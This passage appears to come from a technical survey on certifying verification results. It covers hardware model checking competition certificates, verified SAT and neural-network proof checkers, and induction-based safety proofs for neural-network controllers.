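The 2024 competition required certificates on its bit-level track, where the circuits consist of latches and logic gates. Nine model checkers took part, compared with three in the previous edition four years earlier. Froleyks and colleagues say, based on conversations with participants, that the new rule had made the competition fairer, though the four-year gap may also account for some of the increase. Participants found that adding certificates to a model checker took much less work than writing a correct one.

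The winner, rIC3, solved 248 of the 319 benchmarks within the limit of one hour per benchmark. Validating all of its certificates added 34% to its time on the benchmarks it solved. For the other tools, validation added between 2% and 66%. These increases are small compared with the slowdown of verified model checkers.

The witness circuits were 1.74 times as large as the originals on average (geometric mean), and more than 80% were less than twice as large. In one extreme case, a circuit with fewer than 2,000 gates had a witness with over 7 million. Certifaiger still checked it in under 15 minutes, less time than the model checker had needed to find it. In six cases, solving and checking together took clearly longer than an hour. For five of these, another model checker had found a witness that took less than 100 seconds to check, so the difficulty came from how the first tool built its witness,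 not from the problem itself.

The model checker ABC had dominated the bit-level track since 2008, but it does not produce certificates, so it was excluded when they became mandatory. Froleyks and colleagues therefore ran the 2020 version of ABC against rIC3 on the same hardware, and counted rIC3's answers only if the certificate was also checked within the hour. rIC3 solved 296 of the 324 benchmarks from 2020, and ABC solved 261. On the 2024 benchmarks, rIC3 solved 242 and ABC solved 227. Without the checking requirement, rIC3 would have solved one more benchmark in each set.

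The certificates also exposed many bugs. Before the competition, the organisers tested the entries on many randomly generated circuits, and at first every model checker produced invalid certificates. Most developers fixed the problems, but 44 of the 1,536 certificates in the competition were still invalid. Twenty of these came from one tool, SuperCAR, and were paths that supposedly reached unsafe states. For eight of those benchmarks, other tools had proved the circuit safe. Another 21 were witness circuits that failed one of the five conditions. In those cases the answer "safe" may still have been correct, but it did not count.

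*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports similar results a year later. rIC3 won the bit-level safety track again, with 274 of 330 benchmarks and no invalid certificates. Across all entries, 9 of the 992 witness circuits were invalid. Checking the bit-level certificates took 33 hours in total, compared with 900 for solving, although the solving time seems to include runs that ended without an answer. The organisers also ran a version of ABC outside the ranking. It gave 255 answers, but only 80 would have counted, because it had no certificates for its 167 "safe" answers.

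In the word-level tracks, circuits operate on fixed-width integers instead of single bits. Model checkers do not yet have to certify "safe" answers in these tracks, though the organisers plan to require it. Froleyks and colleagues say that certifying these answers needs SMT solvers that produce their own certificates. Verifiers for learned controllers have a similar problem, since their conditions also involve arithmetic.

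There seem to be no results for 2026. The competition does not take place every year, and the conference that has hosted its recent editions lists no competition report in the *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026). The volume does include *Certificate-Aware Property-Directed Reachability*, in which Ferdowsi and Kovacs (2026) present a version of IC3 designed with certificates in mind. They argue that certificates should be compact and quick to check, whereas most implementations are optimised only to find an answer fast. They train a ranking function on separate problems, freeze it, and use it to order the candidates IC3 has generated. A bad ranking can therefore waste time but cannot cause a wrong answer to be accepted.

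### What the check takes on trust

Once Certifaiger accepts the witness circuit for a "safe" answer, the answer's correctness depends on Certifaiger's code, the SAT solver it calls, and the proof that the five conditions imply safety, but not on the model checker.

Certifaiger reads two circuit files and turns the conditions into formulas. If it built a formula wrongly, it could accept invalid certificates from every model checker in the competition, much as the faulty pooling code affected both verifiers that shared it. It checks the formulas with Kissat, a heavily optimised solver that won the 2024 SAT competition. Certifaiger accepts a witness when Kissat finds no violation of any condition, so each certificate depends on several "unsatisfiable" answers.

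The proof about the format exists only on paper. It is about a page long and not difficult, but the format has changed several times since 2021, and each change needs a new or extended proof. Ishii and Fujii's work in Coq shows that this kind of argument can readily be formalized in a proof assistant. Froleyks and colleagues name a fully verified checker as a future goal.

Sindoni and colleagues remove the paper proof in a different way. Their model checkers output an invariant for the simplified circuit and a little extra information, such as the number of start-up steps they treated separately. The proof assistant PVS then derives the safety of the original circuit, using general theorems about each kind of simplification that Sindoni and colleagues proved once. Developers don't have to construct witness circuits, and the method can be extended to properties other than safety. However,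 it is slower than checking a witness circuit, and PVS passes the remaining logical formulas to the SMT solver Yices and accepts its answers without checking them. Sindoni and colleagues first tried PVS's own methods, which were too slow for large circuits.

### SAT proofs checked inside Lean

The SAT solver is the easiest part to stop trusting, because modern solvers can output a proof. In the widely used LRAT format, each line adds a clause and lists the earlier clauses that justify it. The four-clause example from the Background section needs two such lines. The first adds the clause "x", justified by the first two clauses. The second adds the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy, justified by "x" and the last two clauses. A checker only has to follow the references, and verified checkers for this format exist in several proof assistants.

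A valid SAT proof shows that a list of clauses is unsatisfiable, but not that the clauses describe the right circuit. Kaufmann and Saccomani (November 2026), in *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification*, solved this problem for multipliers, circuits that multiply two binary numbers. The best tools for verifying multipliers combine SAT solving with algebra. One of them replaces a complicated adder at the end of the circuit with a simple one, uses a SAT solver to show that the outputs stay the same, and proves by algebra that the new circuit multiplies correctly. Separate checkers already existed for the SAT proof and the algebraic proof, but none confirmed that the two proofs fit together or that either was about the original circuit.

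Kaufmann and Saccomani have Lean read the circuit file and compute the clauses from it, instead of accepting clauses from the tool. Lean then checks the SAT proof with the verified checker from bv_decide, checks the algebraic proof, and combines the results into one theorem that the circuit in the file is a correct multiplier. They need to prove only one direction of the translation into clauses, that any input on which the two circuits differ would satisfy the clauses. If the clauses are unsatisfiable, there is no such input. Users don't have to trust the external tools or the SAT solver, because a mistake in their output makes the check fail.

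The method certified all 192 multipliers in a standard collection of 64-bit multipliers, and Lean took less than seven minutes for each theorem. SAT proofs of up to 159 megabytes were quick to check. In the slowest cases, most of the time went to the algebraic proof.

This speed depends on running the checkers as compiled code, so users have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Kaufmann and Saccomani also tried doing the whole computation in the kernel, which worked for a 1-bit multiplier but took more than 40 gigabytes of memory for a 2-bit one. Users also have to trust the program that reads the circuit file, since it determines which circuit the theorem is about. Verified checkers outside Lean have similar limits. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists what users still have to trust when a checker is verified down to machine code, including the definitions of the input formats,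 the processor model and the proof assistant itself.

The same design should work for witness circuits. Lean would read the original circuit and the witness, compute the clauses for the five conditions, check a SAT proof for each, and apply a general theorem that the conditions imply safety. Kaufmann and Saccomani did not need induction because a multiplier has no latches. Here, induction would be needed only in the general theorem, since each condition involves at most one step and can be checked on a circuit without latches. Nobody seems to have built this yet, and it is unclear how well it would scale to witnesses with several million gates.

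### Letting a language model rewrite the model checker

*IC3-Evolve* uses certificates to decide which of a language model's changes to keep. It starts from IC3ref, a simple textbook implementation of IC3, and has the language model propose 200 changes, one after another. Each change is limited to certain parts of the search, such as the order in which IC3 blocks states or how it shortens clauses. Each new version runs on 100 competition benchmarks, and a single invalid certificate rules out the change, however much faster the new version is.

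In one case, the language model proposed a new way of cleaning up clauses, and the modified program appeared to solve nine more benchmarks. It would have become the new version if speed and number of answers were the only criteria, but some of its answers failed the check.

The final program solved 94 of 100 benchmarks that were not used in its development, compared with 75 for IC3ref. About half of this gain came from a better SAT solver, since IC3ref solved 85 with the same solver. The final program solved 225 of 302 problems from industry, compared with 198 for IC3ref with the better solver. The improvement came entirely from proving more circuits safe (189 instead of 160), as the final program found slightly fewer circuits unsafe (36 instead of 38).

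The checks in *IC3-Evolve* cover only the answers on the 100 development benchmarks, so a change that causes wrong answers on other circuits could get through. The paper's claim that these checks prevent unsound changes from being deployed is therefore too strong. To catch such errors, users have to keep checking the certificate for every new answer, as the competition does.

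## What happens to the induction when a neural network joins the loop

A learned controller acts on real numbers, such as position and speed, instead of a circuit's bits, and every step of the system depends on a neural network's output. The soundness theorems for k-induction and IC3 still hold for such systems, but the search is no longer guaranteed to end.

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, define the closed loop as a controller step followed by a plant step. With N(s) for the network's action in state s, the transition relation is:

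T(s, s') holds if the plant can move from s to s' under the action N(s).

The action is not part of the state, because the network recomputes it from s in every step.

### The soundness theorems carry over

Ishii and Fujii's theorems cover every I, T and P, and their proofs don't depend on there being finitely many states. The k-induction proof inducts on the number of steps in a path, which is a whole number whatever the states are. The IC3 proof treats frames as sets of states and also counts steps.

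The loop-removal lemma needs more care because it distinguishes paths that repeat a state from paths that don't. No program can decide in general whether two real numbers are equal, since their digits may agree for as long as the program compares them. But the lemma only requires that two states are either equal or different, which follows from the law of the excluded middle, an axiom Ishii and Fujii had already added. Replacing the integers in their Coq files with vectors of real numbers should therefore be enough to restate the theorems for a closed loop.

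### A controller with a delay

Suppose that a controller's command takes one step to arrive. The state is a pair (x, y), where x is the quantity to keep within limits and y is the command on its way:

- x' = y
- y' = N(x), with N(x) = ½·ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(−x)

As in the lane-keeping example, the two neurons together compute a linear function, here N(x) = x/2. The system starts with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, and the property is |x| ≤ 1.

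Ordinary induction fails because (0, 5) satisfies the property but the next state, (5, 0), does not. With k = 1, the step case covers three consecutive states, (x, y), (y, x/2) and (x/2, y/2). If |x| ≤ 1 in the first state, the third state's first coordinate is at most ½ in absolute value, so the step case holds. The base case also holds, since a start state and its successor have first coordinates x and y, both within the limits. So k-induction proves the system safe for all time. Control theorists usually count the assumed states, so they would call the property 2-inductive.

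The proof can be turned into an ordinary invariant, made up of the states that satisfy P and whose successors also satisfy P. Here those are the states with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, and the next state (y, x/2) meets both conditions again. The same construction works for any successful k-induction proof, whether the states are real-valued or made of bits. Let J be the set of states from which all paths of up to k steps stay in P. The base case puts the initial states in J, and the step case ensures that no step leaves J. However, a description of J usually contains k copies of the network. The example avoids this only because y already stores the next value of x.

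Methods that rely on a repeated state to stop do much worse on this system. From (1, 1) it goes to (1, ½), (½, ½), (½, ¼), (¼, ¼) and so on. Both coordinates halve every two steps, so no state repeats and forward search never stops. Backward search doesn't stop either, because the path (4, 4) → (4, 2) → (2, 2) ends in an unsafe state and can be extended backwards forever by doubling, without repeating a state. The soundness theorems for both methods remain true of this system, but no value of k meets their conditions.

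### Why the search may never end

When states are real-valued, k-induction can fail for every k even though the system is safe. For example, the controller N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so with u = N(x) the plant x' = x + u becomes x' = 2x. If the start region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 and the property is x ≤ 1, the system is safe because x never becomes positive. But for any k, the path that starts at 1/2ᵏ passes through k + 1 safe states, the last of which is 1, and then reaches 2. This path repeats no state, so restricting the step case to loop-free paths doesn't help.

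On the same system, IC3 must block whole regions of states. The frame F₁ begins as x ≤ 1, and every x between ½ and 1 has an unsafe successor. If IC3 blocks only the state 0.7, infinitely many others remain, including 0.71. Blocking states one at a time would therefore never finish, whereas on a circuit it would only be slow.

Even blocking whole regions may not be enough for IC3 to terminate. Suppose IC3 generalises to the clause "x ≤ ½", which removes exactly the states with unsafe successors. After it adds a frame, it finds the same states there, with predecessors between ¼ and ½, so F₁ shrinks to x ≤ ¼, then to x ≤ ⅛, and the frames never coincide. The clause "x ≤ 0" also holds initially and after one step, and with it IC3 finishes at once. A poor choice of clause added only one frame in the four-bit example, but here it prevents IC3 from ever finishing.

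No method of choosing regions can solve this problem in every case. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that reachability is undecidable for neural-network controllers even if the plant just adopts the network's output as its next state. In their proof, the network simulates a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a program and two whole-number counters. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one (stopping at zero), or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No program can decide in general whether such a machine halts.

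The network's three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its outputs are their values after one instruction. ReLUs are well suited to this. Subtracting one without going below zero is ReLU(c − 1), and the expression

ReLU(n − m + 1) − 2·ReLU(n − m) + ReLU(n − m − 1)

equals 1 if the line number n is m and 0 if it is any other whole number, so the network can select the right instruction. The closed loop reaches the program's last line exactly if the machine halts. A verifier that could always decide whether the loop reaches that line would therefore decide the halting problem. Six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single initial state are enough.

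It follows that no sound verifier for these systems is complete. Schilling and Zimmermann show that a program can find every violation by searching one step, then two, and so on, for a class of plants that includes this trivial one and linear plants with several modes, such as models of adaptive cruise control. If a sound and complete verifier existed, running it alongside this search would always end with the right answer, which would make the problem decidable. The construction relies on counters that grow without limit, so it is not evidence that a typical vehicle controller is hard to verify.

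This is consistent with the theorem, cited in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026), that a discrete-time system is safe if and only if a barrier function for it exists, because the theorem provides no way to compute one. A barrier function assigns each state a number, low on the initial states and high on the unsafe ones, so that no step leads from low to high. For a safe system, the function can always be 0 on the reachable states and 1 elsewhere, but writing that down requires knowing which states are reachable.

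One way to restore termination is to make the system finite again. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, divide the state space of a taxiing aircraft into rectangular cells and compute which cells the aircraft can enter from each cell. There are finitely many cells, so the process of adding successor cells until no new ones appear must end. The method can raise false alarms because it assumes that every point of a cell can lead to every successor cell. They point out that this error accumulates with each step, so earlier methods could prove only a smaller area safe when the controller ran more frequently, even though running it more frequently usually improves control.

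### Which steps a solver can decide

Induction reduces a claim about unlimited time to questions about one or a few steps. Whether a solver can always answer those questions depends on the functions in the plant and the network.

For a linear plant and a ReLU network, the induction step is decidable. Each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once these choices are fixed, the network is linear. Each case then reduces to checking whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. A network with n neurons may require up to 2ⁿ such cases, and the question about a single pass through the network is NP-complete. The next section describes how solvers avoid checking every case.

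Some safe controllers have no invariant that can be described by linear inequalities with rational coefficients, combined with "and" and "or". Since each invariant check is decidable, a program could list every set of this kind and test each one, and it would find an invariant whenever one exists among them. If every safe system had such an invariant, safety would be decidable for linear plants, which contradicts Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem.

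The inductive step is also decidable in principle for polynomial plants. Tarski proved that a program can decide any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison, and ReLU only adds case distinctions. In practice, the computation required grows so steeply with the number of variables that exact methods work only for small problems.

Nobody knows whether queries that involve exponentials are decidable. Exponentials can come from the plant or from the network itself, since the sigmoid function and tanh, two common alternatives to ReLU, contain them. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that deciding queries about such networks is exactly as hard as deciding the theory of real arithmetic with an exponential function, an old open problem. *Verisig* (2018) had already shown that queries about sigmoid networks are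 decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture, a far-reaching statement about exponentials in number theory, was still unproved in July 2026. *Verisig* also proves decidability for networks with one hidden layer under mild assumptions.

Sines, which occur in almost every model of a vehicle that turns, can make formulas over the real numbers undecidable. The equation sin(πn) = 0 holds exactly when n is a whole number, so a formula with sines and polynomials can express that a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. No algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation. The encoding requires n to range over all real numbers, so it doesn't work for a heading angle that stays within one full turn. However, bounding the angle doesn't by itself provide a decision procedure.

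### Deciding up to a tolerance

The SMT solver dReal gets around these obstacles by solving an easier problem. The user chooses a small tolerance δ, and dReal returns either "unsatisfiable", which means that the formula has no solution, or "δ-satisfiable", which means that it has one after every constraint is loosened by δ. The solver encloses each variable in an interval, computes bounds on the expressions, and narrows or splits the intervals until they are empty or tiny. The method works for any function that a computer can approximate to any desired accuracy, including exponentials and sines, as long as the variables have bounded ranges.

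The tolerance does not affect soundness, because dReal's "unsatisfiable" answers apply to the original formula. It does make the check incomplete, because dReal may return "δ-satisfiable" for a condition that is true.

The delayed controller is such a case. To test the invariant |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, the solver looks for a state in it whose successor is outside. The next x is the current y, so one way to leave requires both |y| ≤ 1 and |y| > 1. No y satisfies both, but y = 1 satisfies the loosened constraints for every positive δ. A different invariant would not help, because the start state (0, 1) leads to x = 1, on the edge of the safe region, where the slightest disturbance would make the system unsafe. For dReal to confirm an invariant reliably, the invariant must satisfy the conditions with a margin. If the property were |x| ≤ 1.2, the invariant |x| ≤ 1.1 and |y| ≤ 1.05 would satisfy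 all three conditions with at least 0.05 to spare, so a tolerance of 0.01 would not affect the result.

Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, used dReal to check a car that follows a straight path. The car's motion involves sines, and its controller is a tanh network with one hidden layer. They looked for a quadratic function that decreases as the car moves, so that the car cannot leave an ellipse around the path. They used simulations and a linear program to find a candidate, which dReal either confirmed or refuted with a counterexample that they used in the next attempt. dReal had to show that the function falls at a rate of more than one millionth, not just that it falls. They report handling networks with a thousand neurons. If the search reaches its iteration limit, it stops without a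 verdict.

### A bridge between the network and the plant

Even a decidable induction step can be too hard to check in practice. An SMT solver can reason about the plant but fails on large networks, while a neural network verifier has the opposite weakness. In 2023, Zhou and Tripakis tried to check the whole step with a network verifier but could not, because a rule such as x' = x + 0.1a combines the network's input x with its output a, and the verifiers of the time did not accept such constraints. Building the plant into the network also failed, because the verifiers did not support adding a network's input to its output.

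So they split the step in two with an intermediate condition B(s, a) on states and actions, which they call a bridge:

1. If s is in J and a = N(s), then B(s, a) holds.
2. If B(s, a) holds and the plant can move from s to s' under a, then s' is in J.

The two implications together give the inductive step, so the method is sound. It is also complete in the sense that a bridge exists whenever J is inductive, because B can be "s is in J and a = N(s)". However, this choice puts the whole network back into the second condition. The difficulty is finding a bridge that is simple and still strong enough.

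In the lane-keeping example, the network computes N(x) = −0.7x, the plant is x' = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.4, and J is |x| ≤ 1. The strongest bridge that mentions only the action is |u| ≤ 0.7. It allows x = 1 with u = 0.7, which puts the vehicle at 1.9, outside J, even without wind. The controller would never do this, because it steers left when the vehicle is on the right, but a bridge about u alone cannot express that.

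Zhou and Tripakis therefore build the bridge from pieces. Their program takes a region of J and computes bounds on the network's output there with AutoLIRPA, the engine of the verifier α,β-CROWN. It then uses z3 to check whether the plant stays in J for every state in the region and every action within the bounds. If not, it halves the region in each dimension and repeats both steps on the smaller regions. For the lane-keeping controller, this produces eight pieces, four on each side of the centre. Those on the right are [0, 0.5], [0.5, 0.75], [0.75, 0.875] and [0.875, 1]. In the outermost piece, u lies between −0.7 and −0.6125, so x' is at most 1.2 − 0.6125 + 0.4 = 0.9875. The program can also find that every state in a region leaves J under every action within the bounds, which refutes the candidate invariant.

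The splitting may go on forever, as Zhou and Tripakis acknowledge. If the limit on the wind rises from 0.4 to 0.5, J is still inductive, because |x'| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But for any piece from a to 1, the bounds allow the action −0.7a in the state x = 1. The next state can then be as large as 1.7 − 0.7a, which exceeds 1 whenever a is less than 1, so the check fails on the outermost piece however small it becomes. As with dReal, the method fails on a true invariant that has no margin.

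Zhou and Tripakis tested the program on an object moving through a two-dimensional maze, with and without noise, using networks with two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons each. Without noise, z3 alone took 52 seconds to check the step for the smallest network and 20 minutes for the one with 56 neurons per layer. It exceeded the one-hour limit for anything larger. The bridge method took at most 5.3 seconds in each of the 18 cases. It proved the candidate inductive in 17 cases and refuted it in the other. The controller in that case may still be safe, since a different invariant might work.

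These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about larger plants. Each split produces four pieces in the maze, which has two state variables, but would produce 1,024 with ten variables. Zhou and Tripakis supplied the candidate invariant by hand and left finding one automatically to future work. The verdict also depends on two large programs that produce no certificates here, so a false bound from AutoLIRPA or a false "unsatisfiable" from z3 would make an incorrect bridge appear valid.

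### Later methods

A bridge that relates the action directly to the state avoids some of the splitting. In the lane-keeping example, the plant stays in J under any action with |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.6, which is easy to prove without looking at the network. The network query is then whether |1.2x + N(x)| can exceed 0.6 for some |x| ≤ 1. It can't, since 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. This takes one query instead of eight pieces. With stronger wind, splitting never ends, but the same approach still works with 0.5 in place of 0.6.

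*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) follows this plan. A person first proves, in a logic for physical systems, that any controller obeying a stated rule keeps the system safe. The proof is by induction over the rounds of the control loop. A network verifier then searches for a state in the invariant where the network breaks the rule. If the verifier is sound and finds none, the controller is safe. After the network is retrained, only this search must be repeated, whereas Zhou and Tripakis's bridge depends on the bounds of one particular network. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) also separate the proof about the plant from the check on the network. They use a proof assistant for the plant and a language called Vehicle, which translates the rule for both the network solver and the proof assistant.

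ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues obtain a similar relation automatically. In each cell they fit a linear formula to the network's output and add enough uncertainty to cover the difference. For the lane-keeping controller the formula would be −0.7x, with no uncertainty. Checking that the uncertainty is large enough is again a query about inputs and outputs together, which they found existing network verifiers handled poorly.

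k-induction has reached this field mainly through barrier functions. Alavi and colleagues use a direct translation: if the function stays below a threshold for K consecutive states, it must also do so in the next. With K = 2, the function |x| satisfies this for the delayed controller. (Their definition also requires a gap between safe and unsafe values, so the unsafe region would have to begin at, say, 1.1.)

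*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more restrictive version. The barrier function may rise by at most ε in one step, must be no higher after k steps than it was before, and must exceed (k − 1)·ε on the unsafe states. It therefore cannot rise enough within those k steps for the system to reach an unsafe state. For the delayed controller, |x| minus a constant fails this test because it rises by 1 in a single step from the start state (0, 1). The larger of |x| and |y|, minus a suitable constant, passes. The neural network here is the barrier function, not the controller. The program alternates between training a candidate and searching for counterexamples until a candidate passes or someone stops the program.

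Special structure in a system, such as monotonicity, can reduce the step check to finitely many evaluations. Alavi and colleagues study monotone systems, in which raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. The delayed controller's closed loop is monotone. To show that it never leaves the region x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1, it is enough to compute the successor of the corner (1, 1). That successor is (1, ½), which is in the region, and every other state in the region has a successor at or below it. Alavi and colleagues used this idea to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. However, the user has to justify the assumption of monotonicity, since no finite number of simulations can establish it.

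There seems to be no published version of IC3 for neural-network controllers. A method like Zhou and Tripakis's could answer its one-step queries, and frames could be unions of boxes. The missing part is generalisation, which would have to turn one bad state into a region large enough to make progress and simple enough for a network verifier to handle. The example with x' = 2x shows that a sensible-looking choice of region can keep IC3 running forever.

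## Proofs that a neural network satisfies a constraint

An induction proof about a learned controller depends on queries about the network. For the lane-keeping controller, the query is whether |1.2x + N(x)| can exceed 0.6 for some |x| ≤ 1. The safety proof is valid only if the verifier's "unsatisfiable" answer to that query is correct. Researchers have tried to make such answers trustworthy in the same two ways as in hardware model checking, by producing a certificate for each answer or by proving the verifier itself sound.

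### How Marabou answers a query

Once every neuron in a ReLU network is fixed as inactive (its output is 0) or active (it passes its input on), the network is linear. A complete verifier can therefore combine a solver for linear constraints with case distinctions on whether neurons are active. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes how the verifier Marabou does this.

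Marabou gives each neuron three variables: its input z, its output f, and the difference a = f − z, which is never negative. The network's weights become linear equations between these variables, and every variable has a lower and an upper bound. The search then works as follows:

1. Marabou computes bounds for all variables, layer by layer, from the bounds on the inputs.
2. It looks for a solution of the equations and bounds, ignoring the ReLUs. It uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. If there is no solution, the current case is unsatisfiable.
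3. If there is a solution and f = ReLU(z) holds for every neuron, the solution is a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, Marabou picks a neuron and splits the case in two. In one half the neuron is inactive (z ≤ 0 and f = 0), and in the other it is active (z ≥ 0 and a = 0). Marabou then returns to step 2 for each half.

A split changes some bounds but not the equations. Marabou does not have to check every combination of cases, because a neuron whose bounds already rule out one case needs no split, and a contradiction found early rules out all the cases below it in the search tree.

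In the lane-keeping example, suppose the question is whether a state with |x| ≤ 1 can lead to x' > 1. Marabou's bounds include their endpoints, so the query becomes x' ≥ 1, which is slightly harder to rule out. Let f = ReLU(x) and g = ReLU(−x). The plant is linear, so its equation can join those of the network:

x' = 1.2x − 0.7f + 0.7g + w

If the solver ignores the ReLUs, it may return x = 0, f = 0, g = 1 and w = 0.4, which gives x' = 1.1. This is not a real counterexample, because ReLU(0) is 0, so g cannot be 1. The verifier therefore splits on the neuron g. If g is inactive, then x ≥ 0 and g = 0. If g is active, then x ≤ 0 and g = −x. Neither case has a solution, so the verifier returns "unsatisfiable".

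If the verifier had split on f instead, the false solution with x = 0 and g = 1 would have remained in both halves, forcing another split. The choice of neuron affects the length of the search and the size of the resulting proof.

### Wrong answers

A verifier's code contains much more than these four steps, and Desmartin and colleagues consider it close to infeasible to prove a mature verifier correct directly. Yet *SoundnessBench* exposed wrong answers from verifiers including Marabou. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports results as verdicts and running times, so a wrong "unsatisfiable" can go unnoticed unless someone has a counterexample.

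Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, document three further errors, all in a program that Leino and colleagues designed to certify that a classifier's answer stays the same if the input moves by at most a distance ε. The program relies on a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes. If the constant is too small, the program certifies answers that are not robust.

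- To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector. For layers with small weights, this addition was larger than the length itself, and the constant came out too small.
- If all the outputs were equal, the program certified the answer for every ε. Such an input can lie exactly on the boundary between two classes, where the slightest change alters the answer.
- For weights around 10⁻³⁸, floating-point arithmetic produced a constant of 0, so the program certified everything.

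Tobler and colleagues exploited the error with small weights. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then certified 98.42% of 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. For 8,682 of these certified images, they found an input within that distance that changed the answer.

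The underlying method was also unsound. It approximates each layer's stretching effect from below, so even a correct implementation could return a constant that is too small.

### A tree of multipliers

A contradiction between linear constraints has a very simple certificate. In the case x ≥ 0 of the lane-keeping query, g is 0 and the equation is x' = 1.2x − 0.7f + w. Three of the constraints, with suitable multipliers, contradict x' ≥ 1:

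- 0.7 times x ≤ f, which always holds for f = ReLU(x)
- 0.5 times x ≤ 1
- 1 times w ≤ 0.4

The first one gives x' ≤ 0.5x + w, and the other two then give x' ≤ 0.9. If x ≤ 0, then g = −x and x' = 0.5x − 0.7f + w. This gives x' ≤ 0.4 because x ≤ 0, f ≥ 0 and w ≤ 0.4.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution, there are multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. The simplex method can produce these multipliers as it runs. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

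The certificate for a whole query is a tree. Each branching point records a split, and each leaf contains the multipliers for one case. A checker walks through the tree, updates the bounds at each split and tests the multipliers at each leaf. The checker doesn't need the simplex method or the rules for choosing neurons.

Marabou stores multipliers only for the equations, because the checker can work out those for the bounds. For x ≥ 0, the two equations that matter are

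1.2x − 0.7f + w − x' = 0 and f − x − a = 0.

Adding 0.7 times the second to the first gives

0.5x − 0.7a + w − x' = 0.

The checker now sets each variable to the bound that makes the left side largest: x = 1, a = 0, w = 0.4 and x' = 1. This maximum is −0.1, so the left side can never be 0.

This format tolerates rounding errors in the multipliers. If Marabou stored 0.69 instead of 0.7, the left side would be 0.51x − 0.01f − 0.69a + w − x', which is at most −0.09, so the proof would still be valid. A solver that computes in floating point can therefore produce certificates that hold in exact arithmetic, provided there is some slack.

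The slack of 0.1 is the invariant's margin. If the wind could reach 0.5, there would be no margin, so the query x' ≥ 1 would have a solution and no certificate could exist.

A mirror-image tree rules out x' ≤ −1. The two trees establish condition 2 for the set |x| ≤ 1, and the other two conditions follow immediately. By the general theorem about inductive invariants, the controller is therefore safe for unlimited time, as long as the plant's equation is right and all arithmetic is exact.

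### The checker in Imandra

Marabou's original checker is an unverified C++ program that uses floating-point numbers. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one that uses exact arithmetic. They wrote it in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the program they proved correct is the one that runs.

Their main theorem states that if the checker accepts a tree, no values satisfy the query's equations, bounds and ReLU conditions together. The proof is by induction on the tree:

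- At a leaf, suppose there were a solution. Then the weighted sum of the equations would be 0, but the checker has computed that it is always negative.
- At a split, every solution has either z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0 for the chosen neuron, so it also solves one of the two halves. If neither half has a solution, the original case has none.

The checker also confirms that each ReLU split refers to a neuron in the query. Without this check, a tree could split on a condition that need not hold and miss solutions.

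Soundness needs only the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, that valid multipliers rule out a solution. The harder direction, that multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, matters for completeness. The proof of the easy direction takes nearly 200 lines, including auxiliary lemmas. As in Ishii and Fujii's Coq development, much of the difficulty was bookkeeping. For example, the bounds refer to variables by position, while the checker processes lists one element at a time.

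Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on queries about a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles and a network that steers a robot. They left out proofs of 5 megabytes or more, and both checkers accepted all the rest.

| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's average solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
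| C++ checker, average | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker, average | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The verified checker took four to five times as long as Marabou took to find the answer. It was about 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on one set and 900 times slower on the other. Desmartin and colleagues suspect the slowdown comes from exact arithmetic and from plain lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search. Verified checkers for SAT proofs have become fast, so the slowdown may be temporary. For now, checking adds far more time than the 34% that certificates added to rIC3's solving time.

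The networks are also small. For larger networks, it is important that Marabou can avoid many splits by tightening bounds with facts about ReLU, for example that ReLU(−x) must be 0 once x ≥ 0 is known. Farkas multipliers alone cannot justify this tightening. The Imandra checker contains code for it but still has no proof that the code is sound, so Desmartin and colleagues switched the feature off for their experiments.

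The checker covers ReLU networks. Extending it to other piecewise-linear functions, such as max, should be fairly easy. Smooth functions such as tanh are harder because Marabou approximates them and does not yet produce proofs for the approximations. This method therefore could not certify the car controller that Tuncali and colleagues checked with dReal, which is a tanh network.

The theorem is about equations and does not cover the program that generates them from a network file. If that program left out a layer, the checker could accept a valid proof about the wrong network. Kaufmann and Saccomani solved the same problem for multiplier circuits by having Lean read the circuit file itself. Desmartin and colleagues plan a similar solution, a verified translation from the specification language Vehicle.

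### Proofs about a smaller network

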